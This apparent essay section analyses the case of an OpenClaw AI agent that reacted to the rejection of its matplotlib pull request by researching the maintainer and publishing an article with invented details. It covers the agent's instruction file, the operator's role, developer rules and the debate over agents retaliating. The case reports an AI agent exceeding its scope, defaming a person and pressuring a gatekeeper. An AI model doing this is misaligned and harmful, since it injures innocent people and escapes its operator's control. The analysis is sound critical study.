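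The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone. But that wasn't why it was closed. One reader of Shambaugh's posts argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code because of its performance rather than because of who submitted it.

### The attack and the apology

The agent replied on the pull request with a link to an article on its own blog and told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison (2026) reproduces the reply in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary with the same title as Shambaugh's post.

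The article was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. It wrote that he had rejected the code out of insecurity, and it presented invented details as facts. The agent correctly said that he had closed the request because an AI agent had submitted it, but it had no evidence for the motives it attributed to him.

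In a second post the agent listed what it had learned from the dispute. The list included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

The agent then posted an apology, which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). It called its response "personal and unfair" and accepted that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits. It added that the right reaction to a decision that seems wrong is to ask for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Removing the article or putting a correction at the top would have taken the agent almost no effort and helped Shambaugh more than a separate post did.

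Even that would not have undone everything. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked straight to its article. This informal count suggests that the article persuaded people who hadn't seen the original discussion. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew its story and admitted the error. Shambaugh also worries that an employer's chatbot might one day find the attack and rate him lower because of it, though there is no sign that this has happened.

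### Who decided to attack

The public record on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, shows what the agent's account did and when. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. The record doesn't include any messages between the agent and its operator.

The operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.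 When the agent passed on complaints about the attack, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh weighs three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions or approval | 75% | The operator denies involvement; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
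| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout, and waited days to come forward |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No known agent had done this before; people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

He therefore puts the chance that a person chose to attack him at 25%. These are his own judgements, and he was the target, but he lists the evidence against the explanation he favours.

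Much of his evidence counts only against the third explanation. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have, and kept working through three nights. That makes a human author very unlikely, but an agent ordered to attack would have worked just as fast. He has to rely largely on the operator's word and the agent's later behaviour to tell the first two explanations apart. The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had corrected it only after the incident, but in the same discussion it also claimed to have deployed itself, so its comments are poor evidence. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might do something like this unprompted, but notes that telling one to do it would also be trivial. The operator's message logs could show whether the operator ordered the attack, if they are genuine.

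Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack, because either people can now order personal attacks easily and untraceably, or software attacks people by itself. That is probably true for the next victim, but the distinction matters more to a designer. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about someone would help if the agent acted alone, but not if the operator wanted the attack.

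### What the instruction file said about conflict

An OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its character. MJ Rathbun's operator published the agent's file, which opens by telling it that it is a "scientific programming God". The passage most relevant to the dispute, headed "Don't stand down", tells the agent to push back when necessary and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. Another line tells it to have strong opinions and stop hedging.

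This advice applies only if the agent is right, and the agent has to decide that for itself. The file doesn't explain how to tell bullying from an ordinary refusal, or how an agent may push back. An agent that mistakes a closed pull request for bullying could read the passage as permission to attack the person who closed it.

Other lines point the opposite way. The file asks for "Charm over cruelty" and tells the agent to read the documentation and check the context. It gives "Don't be an asshole" as its one real rule, along with a ban on leaking private information. An agent that followed those lines would have read matplotlib's contribution policy and accepted the rejection. But the rule's next sentence says everything else is fair game.

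The file helps explain the attack, but nothing in it comes close to ordering one. Shambaugh is struck by how ordinary it is. It contains no instruction to be malicious and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. He thinks the operator probably wrote some of the lines and the agent added or changed others, since OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" had appeared. No one can be sure that the published file is genuine, although the agent posted a version that matched it except for the last few lines.

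The model that wrote the attack is also unknown, because the operator switched between several models from several companies and Shambaugh's posts don't identify which one was responsible. A single incident can't show how much difference the passage on standing down made. A researcher could learn more by giving various models the same file, with and without that passage, and rejecting their code a few hundred times.

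The agent's working conditions may have mattered as much as its personality. Nobody checked its blog posts before publication. The file tells the agent to ask if it gets stuck, but the operator's replies told it not to.

The file also tells the agent that it starts each session fresh and that its files are its memory. If MJ Rathbun had copied "Fight back" from its blog into those files, every later session would have begun with that lesson, perhaps without the facts behind it. Nobody has reported that this happened. But an operator who checks an agent's memory for old grievances should look for general lessons like this one as well as names.

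### Retaliation against a legitimate refusal

The attack was retaliation, but Shambaugh hadn't defected. Unlike the brewery in the bakery example, which had agreed to send yeast and didn't, Shambaugh hadn't agreed to anything. An open-source project can decline a contribution just as a shop can decline a delivery it never ordered, and the agent lost only the work it had put in.

The attack was also an attempt to change his mind. Shambaugh calls it an "influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning that the agent put pressure on someone who controls what goes into widely used software. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. If maintainers began accepting code to avoid being attacked, the threat would be an effective deterrent, and everyone who uses the library would be worse off. The pricing programs in the earlier section similarly harmed outsiders when their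 threats worked.

The agent made the accusation, judged it and carried out the punishment, and its article showed the bias that Boyd and Mathew expect of people who judge their own disputes. A neutral reader could have settled the matter in minutes by reading the contribution policy. The agent had already published the attack when it apologized and gave that policy as the reason for the closure.

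Two other checks on retaliation were missing. Players in the public goods experiments had to pay to punish, which limited how much they could punish, whereas an agent can write one long article after another with almost no effort. Most of the punishments described so far also stop when the punisher changes its behaviour, but an article stays up until someone removes it, and copies may remain even then.

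### Refusing, leaving and reporting

An agent that someone treats badly can do several things short of harming that person.

| Response | Example | What the other person loses | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline one request | Help with that request | The agent |
| Leave | End the conversation or stop trading | Further dealings, at least for now | The agent |
| Report | Send the record to the operator or a moderator | Nothing, unless the recipient acts | The recipient |
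| Harm | Publish an accusation | Reputation, perhaps permanently | The agent |

MJ Rathbun had milder options too. It could have asked why the request was closed, told its operator, or offered its help to a project that welcomes agents. It could also have published its faster code for anyone to use, without mentioning Shambaugh.

These categories overlap in borderline cases. Refusal can do serious harm if the person urgently needs help and can't get it elsewhere, and a false report can make someone lose an account or a job. A report is safer than a public accusation only if the recipient checks it before acting.

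The rules published by model developers mostly keep to the first three rows. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets Claude set boundaries with people who insult or persistently abuse it. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. It may decline to take part in something it objects to, but should not resist through deception or sabotage. For now, it should also more or less rule out exposing human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation.

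In August 2025 Anthropic had also given two Claude models the ability to end conversations in its chat apps. They were to do this as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed, or if the user asked them to, but not if someone might be at imminent risk of harm. The user could start a new conversation immediately, so ending one imposed almost no penalty on them.

Under the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its own models, an agent should act within a scope of autonomy agreed with its user and keep side effects under control. By default it should treat instructions in another agent's messages as information, so a hostile agent can't simply order it to join a feud. It is debatable how far a rule about scope would have restrained MJ Rathbun, whose operator had told it to blog frequently and respond as it liked. Those instructions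 might seem to cover an angry article, but hardly a search for personal information about a volunteer.

Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article if someone asks through their websites, yet some model wrote this one. OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open models and run on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no company can switch them all off.

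Shambaugh's response was mild. He refused the code, explained the policy, asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good.

### The case for letting agents punish people

Refusing and leaving protect an agent but do little to deter abuse. An abusive person can start another conversation, and a fraudster can find another trading partner to cheat. The laboratory evidence in the previous section suggests that some people readily exploit machines that can't respond. If every agent just withdraws, abusers face almost no consequences, and the agents' owners keep bearing the losses.

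Some harm to reputation is also legitimate. Suppose a supplier takes payment for yeast from ten small bakeries and delivers nothing. If one bakery's agent posts an accurate review, it is retaliating, but most people would be glad of the warning. Reputation systems can't work without negative reports. Going to court is slow and may cost more than the yeast was worth, so a rule that agents must never harm anyone's reputation would protect dishonest traders and hurt their next customers.

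Some of Shambaugh's readers defended MJ Rathbun itself. One described it as a conscious mind with hurt feelings and said its apology showed that it took responsibility. Whether language models have feelings is unsettled, but hurt feelings would not excuse the attack, since a person whose work had been rejected would have no right to publish invented details about the reviewer either.

The better argument is for letting agents publish accurate evidence of a real wrong, but only so that others can protect themselves. MJ Rathbun's article wouldn't have qualified, because Shambaugh was entitled to reject the code and the article contained false statements.

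### Error, accountability and unequal power

Even a narrow permission depends on agents judging correctly, and small error rates add up. Suppose an agent deals with 10,000 people, of whom 1% are abusive, and that it recognises all the abusers but wrongly accuses 1% of everyone else. It will punish 100 abusers and 99 innocent people. If the punishment is the end of a conversation, the 99 lose a few minutes. If it is a public accusation, nearly half of the people accused have to defend themselves against something they didn't do. (The error rate is invented. Nobody knows the real one, or how often agents attack people. In November 2026 Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.)

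Someone also has to be accountable for an agent's mistakes. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, which had also published falsehoods about him. The site retracted its article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. Journalists who fabricate quotations can lose their readers' trust, and the fear of that keeps most of them honest. An agent can apologise too, but it can also come back under a new name, and its operator can stay hidden. In a later comment, MJ Rathbun argued that its operator bore less responsibility because the correction had come after the attack. But the lack of earlier guidance makes the operator more responsible, because the operator had given the agent a place to publish and told it not to ask before responding.

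MJ Rathbun also had an advantage over Shambaugh, because it could research and write at any hour at little cost, while he spent hours of the same day drafting his reply. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, since he knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and had frozen his credit reports. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as ready, and points out that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people.

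Retaliation in the repeated games worked partly because each player had something to lose. Shambaugh had a reputation and a career to lose, but the agent had only an account that anyone could replace, so he had no comparable way to deter it.

An agent dealing with the dishonest supplier could send the marketplace its order, proof of payment and delivery record, and leave any penalty to someone who will hear the supplier's side. This is slower than posting an accusation and works only if the marketplace takes complaints seriously, but the marketplace can then reject a false accusation before the public sees it.

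Projects that receive unwanted contributions can likewise penalize the people who run the agents. Later in February, the developers of NuttX, an operating system, voted on whether to adopt matplotlib's AI policy. In that discussion, Jehudi (2026) proposed allowing useful contributions from bots but warning users that they could be banned or reported to GitHub for posting low-value ones. People who could lose their accounts have a reason to supervise their agents, unless they can easily open new accounts. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and their owners traceable and liable, and that require platforms to enforce both.
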